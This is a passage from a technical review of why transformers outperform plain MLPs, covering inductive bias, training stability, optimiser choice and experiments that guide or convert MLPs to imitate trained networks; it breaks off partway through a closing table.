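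Paren measures complexity by the number of bits, not by sensitivity. A parity of half the bits has an average sensitivity of $d/2$, the same as a random function, so a preference for low sensitivity would not lead a network to favor the parity over an arbitrary function that fits the same labels. All the inputs were uniformly random strings, and Paren did not test whether the findings carry over to natural data.

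### Tuning the transformer's bias to each task

If standard transformers suit language particularly well, changing their biases should help less on language than elsewhere. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (July 2026). They replaced the activation function in the transformer's MLP layers, and the exponential in attention, with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They trained the weights on one part of the data and the shape of the curves on another, using several networks with different random starts so that the curves would not suit just one network. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

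Networks with tuned curves learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard transformer, and their results varied less from run to run. On some algorithmic tasks, they also generalised where the standard transformer only fitted the training data. But the gains rarely carried over to other tasks, and many of the tuned designs did worse on them than the standard transformer.

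On language, the gains were small. Teney and colleagues tested twelve combinations of depth and width on a collection of children's stories. Tuning improved next-token accuracy in eleven of them, usually by about half a percentage point or less, but by more than two points in two of the widest models. The tuned designs worked about as well on other text, and the gains were relatively larger on computer code. Nearly all the benefit came from the activation function. Replacing the exponential in attention with a tuned curve barely helped or did harm, and when the curve started as an exact copy of the exponential, training hardly changed it.

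So the standard transformer is close to the best for language among similar designs. That doesn't show that it is better than a plain MLP, which Teney and colleagues did not test. An MLP might also be close to the best among the designs similar to it. Researchers have spent years keeping the transformer variants that worked on language, so we would expect the standard one to suit language well whatever the reason.

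The curves that worked best on the stories looked like short waves. In the earlier tests with random weights, MLPs with wave-like activations produced more complex functions than MLPs with ReLU. Together, these results count against the idea that a stronger preference for simplicity is always better for language.

### Whether natural data reward the preference

For bit strings, researchers can specify the bias in advance. Kövér and colleagues derived it from the architecture, and anyone can calculate the sensitivity of parity or majority before training a network on either function. For natural data, researchers often infer a model's bias from its performance. Teney and colleagues, for example, take the transformer's wide success as a sign that its bias suits real-world data. That may be true, but it can't explain the success, because the success is the evidence for it.

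Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a finding by Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell that practical language tasks usually have much lower sensitivity than parity. In their own experiment on sentences from film reviews, networks took much longer to fit random labels than the true ones, so natural labels are evidently far simpler than random ones. But this would help any network that prefers simple functions, including an MLP. On two sets of film reviews, transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs, although they did in Vasudeva and colleagues' tests on pairs of sentences.

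Sensitivity also misses some of the structure that matters most. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't alter the average effect of changing one pixel, but it reduced MLP-Mixer's accuracy on ImageNet by almost half. Sensitivity also doesn't capture what makes a task hard for plain MLPs. In a look-up where ten bits name one of 1,024 others and the answer is the value of the named bit, flipping the named bit always changes the answer and flipping each of the ten address bits changes it half the time, so the average sensitivity is $1+10/2=6$. The majority of the same 1,034 bits has an average sensitivity of about 26. The look-up is much simpler by this measure, but plain MLPs need many examples to learn look-ups, while a single neuron can compute the majority.

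A more direct test would lower an MLP's sensitivity to the transformer's level and measure how much of the gap in test accuracy closes. Vasudeva and colleagues' penalty would work on an MLP too, but they applied it only to Vision Transformers. None of these studies measured the sensitivity of a plain MLP on text.

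## Optimisation and training stability

A bias towards the right functions is of little use if training never reaches a good fit. Two separate claims are that gradient descent finds good weights more readily in transformers than in MLPs, and that transformers train more stably, with less risk that the loss diverges or the network collapses. Either could be true without the other, because a network can train smoothly and end up with a useless solution, or reach an excellent one only in the few runs that don't diverge.

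### A guarantee for look-ups

The clearest result in favour of the first claim is a theorem by Wang and colleagues. They proved that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to do sparse token selection, under these assumptions:

- The network has one attention head and no MLP, and a single matrix $W$ replaces the product of the query and key matrices.
- Training uses the exact expected loss, as if data were unlimited.
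- All weights start at zero.
- Each token carries a random position code, and the codes keep changing during training.
- The network receives a ready-made query for the named positions.
- The number of named positions, $q$, is at least two and doesn't grow with the number of tokens, $T$.

In this set-up all positions are statistically alike, so the expected gradient can't favour one over another. Training therefore changes only two numbers, $C$ and $\alpha$:

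$$W=C\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&I\end{bmatrix},\qquad V=\alpha\begin{bmatrix}I&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first block of each matrix acts on a token's content and the second on its position code. $W$ ignores content and compares position codes, while $V$ copies the content and drops the code. If the codes are exactly perpendicular, each named position gets an attention weight of

$$\frac{1}{q+(T-q)e^{-C}}.$$

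With 200 tokens and three named positions, those positions together get 1.5% of the attention at $C=0$, 69% at $C=5$ and 99.7% at $C=10$. During training, $C$ grows and $\alpha$ approaches 1, so the network ends up averaging the right tokens. The guaranteed number of steps is large and grows roughly as the cube of $T$ or somewhat faster, partly because the theorem requires a smaller learning rate for longer inputs.

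The learned rule also works on inputs longer than those in training, because comparing two codes doesn't depend on how many other tokens there are. With $C=10$ and 400 tokens, the three named positions still get 99.4% of the attention. Wang and colleagues proved that going from length $T_1$ to $T_2$ multiplies the error by at most a constant times $(T_2/T_1)^2$. They trained a network on inputs of 200 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 400. With changing codes, the error on the longer inputs approached zero. With fixed codes, it stayed above a certain level, presumably because the network had never seen the codes for positions 201 and above.

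These results don't compare how well the two architectures train. For MLPs, Wang and colleagues proved only the lower bound on width, which doesn't rule out an MLP that is wide enough. Nobody has shown that gradient descent on the expected loss would fail to train such an MLP on this task.

### Finding two relevant bits

Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem on sparse XOR also shows that the transformer can learn the task quickly, finding the two hidden bits out of $d$ in a single gradient step. Each head has a query vector, which it compares with the position codes. The first gradient pushes both query vectors towards the codes of the two relevant positions by an amount of order $1/d^2$, and towards all other codes by less. A very large learning rate magnifies this difference, and the exponential in attention then makes each head put almost all of its weight on one relevant position. The two query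 vectors start as exact opposites, so the heads select different bits.

The learning rate has to be at least $m^{3/2}d^2$, where $m$ is the length of the position codes and $d$ is the number of bits. One experiment used 30 bits and 20-dimensional codes, which gives a minimum of about 80,000. At that rate, standard attention learned the task within a few passes through the data in almost every run. Attention without the exponential succeeded in only about half of the runs, and took much longer when it did. At a more usual learning rate of 2, standard attention still learned the task, but gradually.

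The theorem doesn't show that transformers need fewer examples than MLPs. Its guarantee for finite data requires about $md^4$ examples, whereas the paper cites a proof by Margalit Glasgow that an MLP can learn the task from a number roughly proportional to $d$. Han and Ghoshdastidar believe their bound is loose, and their transformers needed far fewer examples in practice, but the built-in multiplication made the transformer's task easier.

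When the parity involves more bits, adding attention heads speeds up the search for the relevant positions, according to *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024). Accuracy rises at the same time as attention to those positions.

### Why attention learns late

In most of these studies, attention learns slowly at first. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, explain this with a very simple task, which is to decide whether a string contains a certain symbol. The network has to find out from examples which symbol it is. It gives each symbol $i$ an attention score $\alpha_i$ and an output weight $\beta_i$, and computes

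$$f=\sum_i\beta_i\gamma_i-1,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i}=\gamma_i\Big(\beta_i-\sum_j\beta_j\gamma_j\Big),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention that symbol $i$ gets. The derivative on the right is zero if all the output weights are equal. Attending more to one symbol then makes no difference, so the gradient can't tell the network where to look. If the output weights are random, the first attention step follows those random differences instead of the target.

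They proved that training fails for at least one target symbol if it updates only the attention scores, only the output weights, or attention for a single step and then the output fully. Taking one step on the output, then one on attention, and then training the output further can reach any desired accuracy. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the attention-first order reached 76% accuracy, and the output-first order reached 100%. Ordinary training, which updates everything together, also reached 100% and followed the output-first order, although nothing imposed that order. The same order appears in Wang and colleagues' proof, where $C$ can't start to grow until $\alpha$ is above zero.

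The order matters less in larger networks. When a network with four heads had to find two symbols, training attention alone reached 94%, the three-step plan 93%, and ordinary training 99%. With several heads, some probably favour a relevant symbol by chance from the start.

### Sudden jumps in language models

Late learning of attention also occurs in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues, examined the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. The study used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. In one test, the models had to complete a repeated string. For instance, after "1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8", the next token should be 9.

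The probability of the right answer stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different random starts. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same text through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded where its heads attended. They then forced 16 heads of the earlier checkpoint to attend to the same places, leaving its other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already use the right tokens but had not learned to attend to them, which fits the order that Han and Ghoshdastidar described. The test is weaker because the researchers chose the 16 heads by how much each one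 raised the probability of the right answer on that same text. They also used only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Baherwani and colleagues then studied artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In the linear map task, the network sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The three positions for each output bit never change. A one-layer transformer learned this in jumps, usually getting one more output bit right each time. When they added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions, the long waits between jumps disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once.

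With cellular automata, the transformer took longer to start learning as the number of cells increased, although the rule depended only on neighbouring cells. With 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same kind of bonus, it started learning after about 100 steps regardless of the number of cells. The main difficulty was evidently finding the pattern, which became harder with longer inputs.

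MLP-Mixer did much better than the transformer on the linear map task and somewhat worse on the other. In the linear map task, the relevant positions are the same for every input, so Mixer can store them in its fixed weights. When the number of input bits rose from 16 to 32, Mixer still made reasonable progress while the transformer made none. Five other alternatives to attention, including Mamba, did worse than the transformer on both tasks, so removing attention doesn't by itself make patterns easier to learn.

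Adding layers made the transformer worse at linear maps, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed completely within 10,000 steps. Adding heads helped, and a transformer with 128 heads learned the task quickly even though each head worked with single numbers. This is probably because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

These results don't support a general claim that gradient descent works better in transformers. Paren's finding that more varied data slow a transformer's training on parities also counts against it. The evidence is better for a narrower claim about plain MLPs, which failed at regression on long contexts in Tong and Pehlevan's experiments even though good weights existed. But Mixer succeeded there too, so weight sharing may make good weights easier to find. Baherwani and colleagues note that content-dependent patterns may behave differently from the fixed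 ones in their artificial tasks. Attention ought to have its largest advantage on content-dependent patterns, but no comparison here tests how quickly an MLP learns them.

### How attention makes tokens alike

Engineers have met many problems in training transformers, which complicates the second claim, that transformers train more stably. One problem comes from averaging. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that a deep stack of attention layers makes all the tokens identical if nothing counteracts it. They called this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

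Let $r$ measure how far the tokens are from being identical. After one attention layer, the difference is at most $cr^3$, where $c$ depends on the size of the weights, the number of heads and the length of the query vectors. After $L$ layers it is at most

$$c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,r^{3^L}.$$

With $c=1$ and $r=0.5$, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

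The cube arises because similar tokens also have similar queries and keys. Differences between the tokens' attention weights are of order $r^2$, and these weights average values that themselves differ only by about $r$. Each layer therefore makes the tokens more alike, so their attention weights differ even less in the next layer. The bound guarantees a collapse only when $c$ and $r$ are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it in a much wider range of cases.

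Dong and colleagues found that residual connections prevent the collapse by adding a layer's input to its output, which preserves the original differences between tokens. The MLPs between attention layers only slow the collapse. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard range, doesn't help.

The collapse also makes training harder, as *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) notes. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), a standard deep transformer without residual connections could not be trained on WikiText-103, even with normalisation. It trained successfully when attention was changed to limit the mixing of tokens at the start of training. One such method makes each token initially attend mostly to itself, which has much the same effect as a residual connection. According to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), training this way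 takes about five times as many steps to reach the same performance as training with residual connections.

That paper also cites experiments by Ji and colleagues in which removing the residual connections around attention made training fail, while removing them around MLPs or convolutions did much less harm. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy, which is to make the matrix of attention weights orthogonal so that mixing preserves the overall differences between tokens instead of averaging them away.

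### When attention becomes too narrow

Attention can also fail in the opposite way, by concentrating almost entirely on single tokens. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the entropy of the attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_T$,

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_j\log a_j.$$

The entropy of attention weights measures how evenly attention is spread across tokens. For 200 tokens, it is 5.3 if all get equal weight and 0 if one gets everything. "Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse" found that entropy fell close to zero when training became unstable, across several kinds of task. Unlike rank collapse, which shrinks the gradients of the queries and keys, entropy collapse tends to come with very large gradients. It happened even in networks with many normalisation layers.

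To test whether low entropy causes the instability, Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied all the attention scores in a Vision Transformer by ten, which makes attention much narrower. Doing this after 10 passes through the data, when the learning rate was still rising, made training unstable. When they did it after 50 passes, the network recovered, but with lower accuracy than one they had left alone.

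The difference has to do with the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. For a loss of $\lambda w^2/2$ with a single weight $w$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

If the sharpness $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. Zhai and colleagues found that the early change raised the sharpness above the corresponding limit for their optimiser, while the later one did not. This limit also helps explain warm-up, the practice of starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually, because a small learning rate allows more sharpness before training diverges.

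They also measured how easily an ordinary Vision Transformer fails. Starting from a well-tuned recipe, they tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, and seven diverged. Their remedy replaces each weight matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat W=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector and $\gamma$ is a number that the network learns. This doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it keeps the attention scores from growing too fast. All eight combinations then converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4% on ImageNet, and without layer normalisation.

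In other runs, Zhai and colleagues also removed warm-up and replaced Adam with LARS, a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that scales the step for each layer. The network therefore still needed some adjustment between layers.

### The need for Adam

Unlike Adam, SGD uses the same learning rate for every weight. It works about as well as Adam on convolutional networks but much worse on transformers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Why Transformers Need Adam* that this is because different parts of a transformer have very different curvature. They estimated the spectrum of curvatures for each weight matrix in each network, then measured how much these spectra differed at the start of training.

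| Network | Average difference between spectra |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 0.09 and 0.10 |
| MLP-Mixer | 34.9 |
| BERT | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 83.2 |
| ViT-base | 286.4 |

SGD fell further behind Adam as the difference grew. To see why, suppose one group of weights has curvatures of 1 and 2 and another has curvatures of 1,000 and 2,000. A single learning rate has to be small enough for the curvature of 2,000, which makes progress along the curvature of 1 extremely slow. If each group has its own learning rate, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature that each rate has to handle falls from 2,000 to 2. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) restates this explanation and gives a proof for quadratic problems of this kind.

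*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) gives formulas for the curvature of one attention layer that show where such differences come from. The curvature for the value weights depends on the square of the token vectors, much as in an MLP, while one part of the curvature for the query weights depends on the sixth power of the token vectors. If every token vector doubled in length and the attention weights stayed the same, the first would grow 4-fold and the second 64-fold. Normalisation helps by keeping the token vectors at a similar length.

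Adam also outperforms SGD on some models without attention, such as MLP-Mixer. Zhang and colleagues then rescaled the layers of a plain four-layer MLP to make their curvatures differ. The more the curvatures differed, the worse SGD did compared with Adam. They say that uneven curvature is an important cause of Adam's advantage but don't claim it is the only one.

### Sharpness in transformers and MLP-Mixer

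One comparison does seem to favour transformers over MLPs. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) measured the sharpness of three networks trained on ImageNet with only simple data augmentation. It also retrained them with SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

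| | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sharpness | 180 | 739 | 1,644 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 74.6% | 66.4% |
| Sharpness with SAM | 42 | 21 | 23 |
| Accuracy with SAM | 79.3% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

After training, Mixer's sharpness was more than twice ViT's, and both values were far higher than the convolutional network's. Mixer also scored worst on Chen and colleagues' estimate of how easily gradient descent can train each network. Yet Mixer reached the lowest training loss of the three, so its lower accuracy on new images was again due to estimation error. The training method contributes to this error because it affects which well-fitting solution the network reaches.

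SAM reduced the gap between ViT and Mixer from 8.2 percentage points to 2.5, so most of the gap in this experiment depended on the optimiser. This doesn't prove that sharpness caused the gap, because SAM also more than doubled Mixer's training loss and may have helped by preventing overfitting. Stronger data augmentation has a similar effect. The gap was only 3.3 points with the recipe that Tolstikhin and colleagues used.

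Removing the normalisation of attention weights from ViT made it behave more like Mixer. Its training loss fell to 0.56, its sharpness rose to 1,236 and its accuracy dropped to 70.5%. In this case, attention's limits on the mixing weights made the training data harder to fit but improved generalisation.

The evidence on sharpness is also mixed. Ormaniec and colleagues cite a study by Park and Kim in which transformers had a smoother loss than convolutional networks, with smaller curvatures but more directions that curve downwards.

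### Whether stability favours transformers

The evidence gives no reason to think that transformers are naturally more stable to train than MLPs. A transformer's attention weights can collapse onto one token, and the representations of different tokens can become identical. Neither can happen in a plain MLP, which has no attention weights or separate tokens. Transformers train well because engineers have found ways around these problems, but these fixes require more components and more careful tuning. This counts against Kratsios and Furuya's suggestion that training stability may explain the transformer's advantage.

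Much of the transformer's training stability comes from residual connections and normalisation, which MLPs can also use. Sun and Iyyer's MLP language model did far worse without its residual connections. Comparing a modern transformer with an MLP that lacks these components would therefore exaggerate the benefit of attention. When both networks have them, the components can explain the remaining gap only if they help transformers more.

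None of these studies trained plain MLPs and transformers of similar size on the same text, with many random starts and learning rates, and counted how often each diverged. The closest to such a direct test is Tong and Pehlevan's regression experiment, where the Mixers handled long contexts more reliably than the transformers did.

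## Whether MLPs can hold a solution that they fail to learn

When an MLP does worse than a transformer, it may be too small to represent a good solution, or training may have failed to find one that it can represent. Kratsios and Furuya proved that suitable weights exist for a large enough MLP. For an MLP of practical size, we can test whether such weights exist by giving it a good solution, or helping it towards one, and measuring how well it performs. If it does well, approximation power was not the obstacle at that size.

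Comparing errors on training data and new data can show why ordinary training missed a solution that an MLP reached with help. Suppose the MLP that had help gets 5% of the training examples and 20% of new ones wrong. If ordinary training leaves an MLP of the same size with 30% errors on the training examples, optimisation has failed, because much better weights exist. If ordinary training also reaches 5% but gets 40% of new examples wrong, the MLP has fitted the training data with the wrong function, so the problem is inductive bias.

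A trained network used to help an MLP can also pass on what it learned from its data. An untrained network with the same architecture is a useful control because it has no knowledge of the task. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an MLP that imitates another network badly may have too few neurons, or it may have had too little data or training.

### Rewriting a convolutional network as an MLP

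To study what convolutions contribute, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, rewrote a convolutional network as a fully connected one and trained it further. The rewriting is exact because a convolution is a fixed linear operation. A filter with weights $a$ and $b$ that slides over three pixels computes

$$\begin{bmatrix}a&b&0\\0&a&b\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{bmatrix}.$$

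This is an ordinary fully connected layer in which two of the six weights are zero and the others repeat. After the conversion, training can change all six independently.

The network had three convolutional layers with 64 channels each and classified CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Even for images this small, a first layer of 3-by-3 filters that keeps the image's size would have 1,728 weights, and its fully connected equivalent would have 201 million. The converted network kept the convolutional network's pooling steps, which take the largest value in each small area of the image, so it was not quite a plain MLP. The MLP that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained from scratch for comparison had the same architecture.

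The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy on new images, and the MLP trained from scratch reached 57.5% at best. An MLP converted from an untrained convolutional network and then trained reached 62.5%, which closes about a third of the gap. When the conversion came after about 20 passes through the data, the resulting MLP did better than the convolutional network.

The converted networks' training loss fell to zero no matter when they were converted, and d'Ascoli and colleagues state that training can minimise the loss with or without the convolutional constraints. Optimisation was therefore not the obstacle. An MLP of this size can hold a good solution, but ordinary training finds a function that fits the training data and generalises less well, as the inductive bias account predicts.

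The starting weights have a lasting effect because gradient descent only adds updates to them, and d'Ascoli and colleagues used no penalty that would shrink them. After training, the weights that a convolution would fix at zero had at most 8% of the size of all the weights together, compared with 97% in the ordinary MLP. The sample-complexity bound for rotationally invariant learners also doesn't apply to this kind of start, because it requires initial weights that favour no direction.

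The newly freed weights learned rough silhouettes of whole objects. These weights were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the convolutional part, which may be how some converted networks became more accurate than the original. The learning rates of the two kinds of network are hard to match fairly. However, the results were similar with Adam, and with the larger AlexNet on images from 100 classes.

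Modern networks are harder to study this way. According to *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), the fully connected networks that could represent high-performing convolutional ones are too large. Transformers are also difficult because their attention weights change with the input. No fixed matrix can reproduce an attention layer, so an MLP has to approximate it.

### Training MLPs to imitate attention

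In *Rethinking Attention* (2023), Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues trained MLPs to do this in a translation model. Their transformer was a smaller version of Vaswani and colleagues' original, with 128 numbers per token instead of 512. It had six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. Self-attention mixes information between tokens in the same sentence, while cross-attention brings information from the source sentence into the translation.

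They first trained the transformer normally and recorded each attention layer's inputs and outputs. For each of these layers, they then trained a separate MLP with one hidden layer to reproduce the outputs from the inputs. Each MLP received the whole sentence, padded to 50 tokens, as one vector of 6,400 numbers. Finally, they replaced the attention layers with the MLPs and left the rest of the transformer unchanged.

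The table shows the average share of the transformer's BLEU score that the modified models kept. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The averages cover translation between English and German and between English and French, in both directions.

| Attention replaced | Smallest MLPs | Largest MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 75% | 99% |
| Decoder self-attention | 92% | 99% |
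| All self-attention | 70% | 97% |
| Cross-attention | 13% | 41% |
| All attention | 10% | 41% |

The MLPs can therefore approximate self-attention over 50 tokens, but they need many more weights. The attention layer had about 60,000 parameters, while the MLPs that replaced it had between 320,000 and 41 million each.

The width bound for sparse token selection requires as many first-layer neurons as there are numbers in the input. Going by their layer sizes, the largest MLPs had about 3,200 hidden neurons, half the length of the input. Fewer neurons were enough because text is compressible and because a shortcut around each attention layer carries every token's own vector forward.

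In one variant, Bozic and colleagues had the MLP replace this shortcut as well. With the smallest MLPs in the encoder, the score fell from 75% of the original to about 2%, because all information about the sentence now had to pass through about 25 neurons. With the largest MLPs, the score was still 95% of the original. A narrow layer therefore loses vital information about real text, but real text requires far less width than the bound for random tokens.

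Cross-attention was the part that the MLPs could not imitate. Bozic and colleagues suggest that MLPs may not be expressive enough for the more complex interaction between two sentences. This would fit gMLP's weakness at relating two pieces of text, but the evidence is weak. Enlarging the MLPs further did not help, so too few neurons alone is unlikely to be the cause, though more layers might have helped. Each MLP was also trained on the original transformer's activity but used in a modified transformer, whose activity was slightly different. Cross-attention is the decoder's only access to the source sentence, so mistakes there do more damage than mistakes in self-attention.

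Bozic and colleagues report only translation scores on test sentences. Training error would help explain why the MLPs imitated cross-attention badly. If they did badly even on the training sentences, they were too small or optimisation failed. If they did well on those but badly on new ones, 200,000 training sentences were too few.

*Rethinking Attention*, a student abstract published by the AI conference AAAI, concludes that current optimisation methods cannot train these models from scratch, but it reports no results from such training. It also gives no score for a model with self-attention removed. The smallest MLPs kept 92% of the score when they replaced self-attention in the decoder, so self-attention may have contributed little there.

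Later work on replacing attention has mostly used other substitutes. *FAR* (2025) replaces all the attention in a pretrained transformer with bidirectional LSTMs. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) trains a more efficient form of attention to imitate each layer, then keeps full attention in some layers. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) examines how the difficulty of replacing a layer depends on how sparse its attention is, and makes attention sparser so that simpler sequential modules can imitate it. These substitutes all share weights across tokens, so this work doesn't test whether a plain MLP could replace attention.

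### Guidance from another network

An MLP can also learn its task and imitate another network at the same time. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, call this guidance. The MLP minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_iG_i)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_i^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_i^2)}}\right).$$

For a batch of 256 images, $K_i$ is a 256-by-256 table of the similarities between the MLP layer $i$'s representations of the images, after centring, and $G_i$ is the same table for the corresponding layer of the guide. The fraction is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. The two layers can have different widths because the fraction compares only the similarities between images.

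The guide was ResNet-18, either trained or with random weights, and the task was ImageNet. The table shows how often the right class was among a network's top five predictions.

| MLP | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers of 2,048 neurons | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| 3 layers of 8,192 neurons | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |

The experiment shows that ordinary training found worse solutions than the same MLPs could represent. But these MLPs remained poor classifiers compared with ResNet-18, which scored 89.2%. Although they would have about 500 million and 1.4 billion weights at ResNet-18's usual image resolution, the experiment doesn't show that they could represent a solution as good as ResNet-18's.

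Training and test error suggest that the two MLPs had different problems. The deep MLP overfitted almost immediately when trained without a guide. Guidance stopped the overfitting and also lowered the training loss, so ordinary training had led to both poor generalisation and poor optimisation. The wide MLP's training loss levelled off too early, which suggests that optimisation was its main problem.

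When Subramaniam and colleagues removed the guide after 150 steps, about 3% of the first pass through ImageNet, the deep MLP still didn't overfit. They conclude that better starting weights for such networks probably exist, much as d'Ascoli and colleagues found for converted networks.

What the guide passes on is less clear. In another test, the untrained guide received random noise while the MLP received images, and this too prevented overfitting. Subramaniam and colleagues take this as further evidence that guidance transfers the guide's architectural bias. But a guide that receives only noise provides no information about which images are alike. It may just keep the MLP's activity for different images from becoming too similar, which could help any very deep network.

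Another result gives their interpretation stronger support. They guided one deep MLP with ResNet-18 and another with a Vision Transformer, then measured how often the two MLPs made mistakes on the same images. After correcting for accuracy, they found that this overlap matched the overlap between ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer.

On text and other sequences, Subramaniam and colleagues used transformers to guide recurrent networks, not MLPs. On WikiText-103, a recurrent network's perplexity fell from 69.2 to 40.0 with a trained transformer as its guide and to 59.6 with an untrained one. The transformer itself had a perplexity of 34.2, but with a longer context. When copying sequences of 20 to 40 values, the recurrent network improved from 14% to 43% with an untrained guide, still far below the transformer's 97%, so exact copying was evidently hard to transfer.

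### Replacing a network layer by layer

The strongest result for MLPs so far comes from a successor to guidance. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (like the ship)*, replaced the convolutions in ResNet-18 one at a time with fully connected layers. After each replacement, they trained all the new layers to match the original network's internal similarities. Once they had replaced every convolution, they trained the whole network on ImageNet in the usual way.

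| How the MLP trained | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.0% |
| Matching an untrained ResNet-18 first | 60.9% |
| Matching a trained ResNet-18 first | 62.1% |

All three had the same training budget, and the trained ResNet-18 scored 69.7%. Ordinary training therefore missed solutions at least 22 percentage points better than the one it found. The untrained guide provided nearly all of this improvement, so most of it can't come from knowledge of the images. As a check, Subramaniam and colleagues had the MLP imitate the guide's final answers instead of its internal activity. This worked almost as well with a trained guide (59.1%), but with an untrained guide the MLP scored 31.1%, worse than after ordinary training.

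The MLP is large, but it has been built. To save weights, each new layer first compresses its input to between 256 and 1,024 numbers. Even so, ResNet-18's layer sizes imply at least 1.2 billion weights for images of 224 by 224 pixels, about a hundred times as many as ResNet-18 has. The MLP kept ResNet-18's batch normalisation, and presumably its shortcuts and pooling, so some knowledge of image structure was built into it. That may be partly why it reached 40.0% even with ordinary training, compared with 31.7% for Bachmann and colleagues' plain MLP.

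Subramaniam and colleagues describe the improvement as the gap between what an MLP can represent and what it learns through direct optimisation. But they report accuracy only on new images, so we can't tell whether the cause is poor optimisation or a poor inductive bias. If the ordinary MLP fitted the training images as well as the guided one, the cause is a poor inductive bias, as in d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment. If it fitted them less well, poor optimisation is at least part of the cause.

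The order of replacement made a large difference. When Subramaniam and colleagues fitted each layer separately and then combined them, accuracy was only 45.1%, even after they trained the whole network further. Bozic and colleagues also fitted their MLPs separately, but didn't train the whole model afterwards. Their failure with cross-attention may therefore be due more to the method than to a limit on what MLPs can represent.

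Subramaniam and colleagues also replaced the attention in DINOv2, a pretrained Vision Transformer, with MLPs that process each patch separately and so cannot pass information between patches. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 72.6%, or to 68.7% without the matching step. The loss was modest because patches in DINOv2 attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and because the final layer still combines all the patches. The researchers expect worse results on tasks such as outlining every object in a picture.

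The language experiment again used recurrent networks, as substitutes for the attention in GPT-2. With texts of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, their perplexity was 119.4 after ordinary training, 58.3 with an untrained guide and 50.6 with a trained one, compared with 37.5 for GPT-2. Here too, much of the architecture's apparent limit came from how it was trained. But a recurrent network applies the same weights to every token, so this doesn't show that a plain MLP would improve as much.

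### The missing experiment on language models

None of these studies turned a transformer language model into a plain MLP and compared the result with the same MLP trained from scratch. The comparison needs texts long enough that training from scratch fails. Chen and colleagues' MLP, for instance, learned without a teacher when it had only two numbers to multiply.

The size of the MLPs limits how far such an experiment can go. Bozic and colleagues' largest MLPs had about as many weights as the square of the number of inputs. By that rule, for a text of 128 tokens with 256 numbers each, an MLP would need about a billion weights per attention layer, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage. For 1,000 tokens with 1,000 numbers each, it would need a trillion per layer, and current language models read much longer texts.

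The experiment would also need a fixed collection of text that every network reads many times. If a model sees each text only once, its training loss is practically a test loss, and comparing the two reveals nothing. One MLP would start from an imitation of a trained transformer, another from an imitation of an untrained one, and a third from ordinary random weights. The accounts predict different results:

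| Account | MLP that starts from a trained transformer's solution | MLP trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation power at limited size | Worse than the transformer even on the training text, especially with long contexts | The same |
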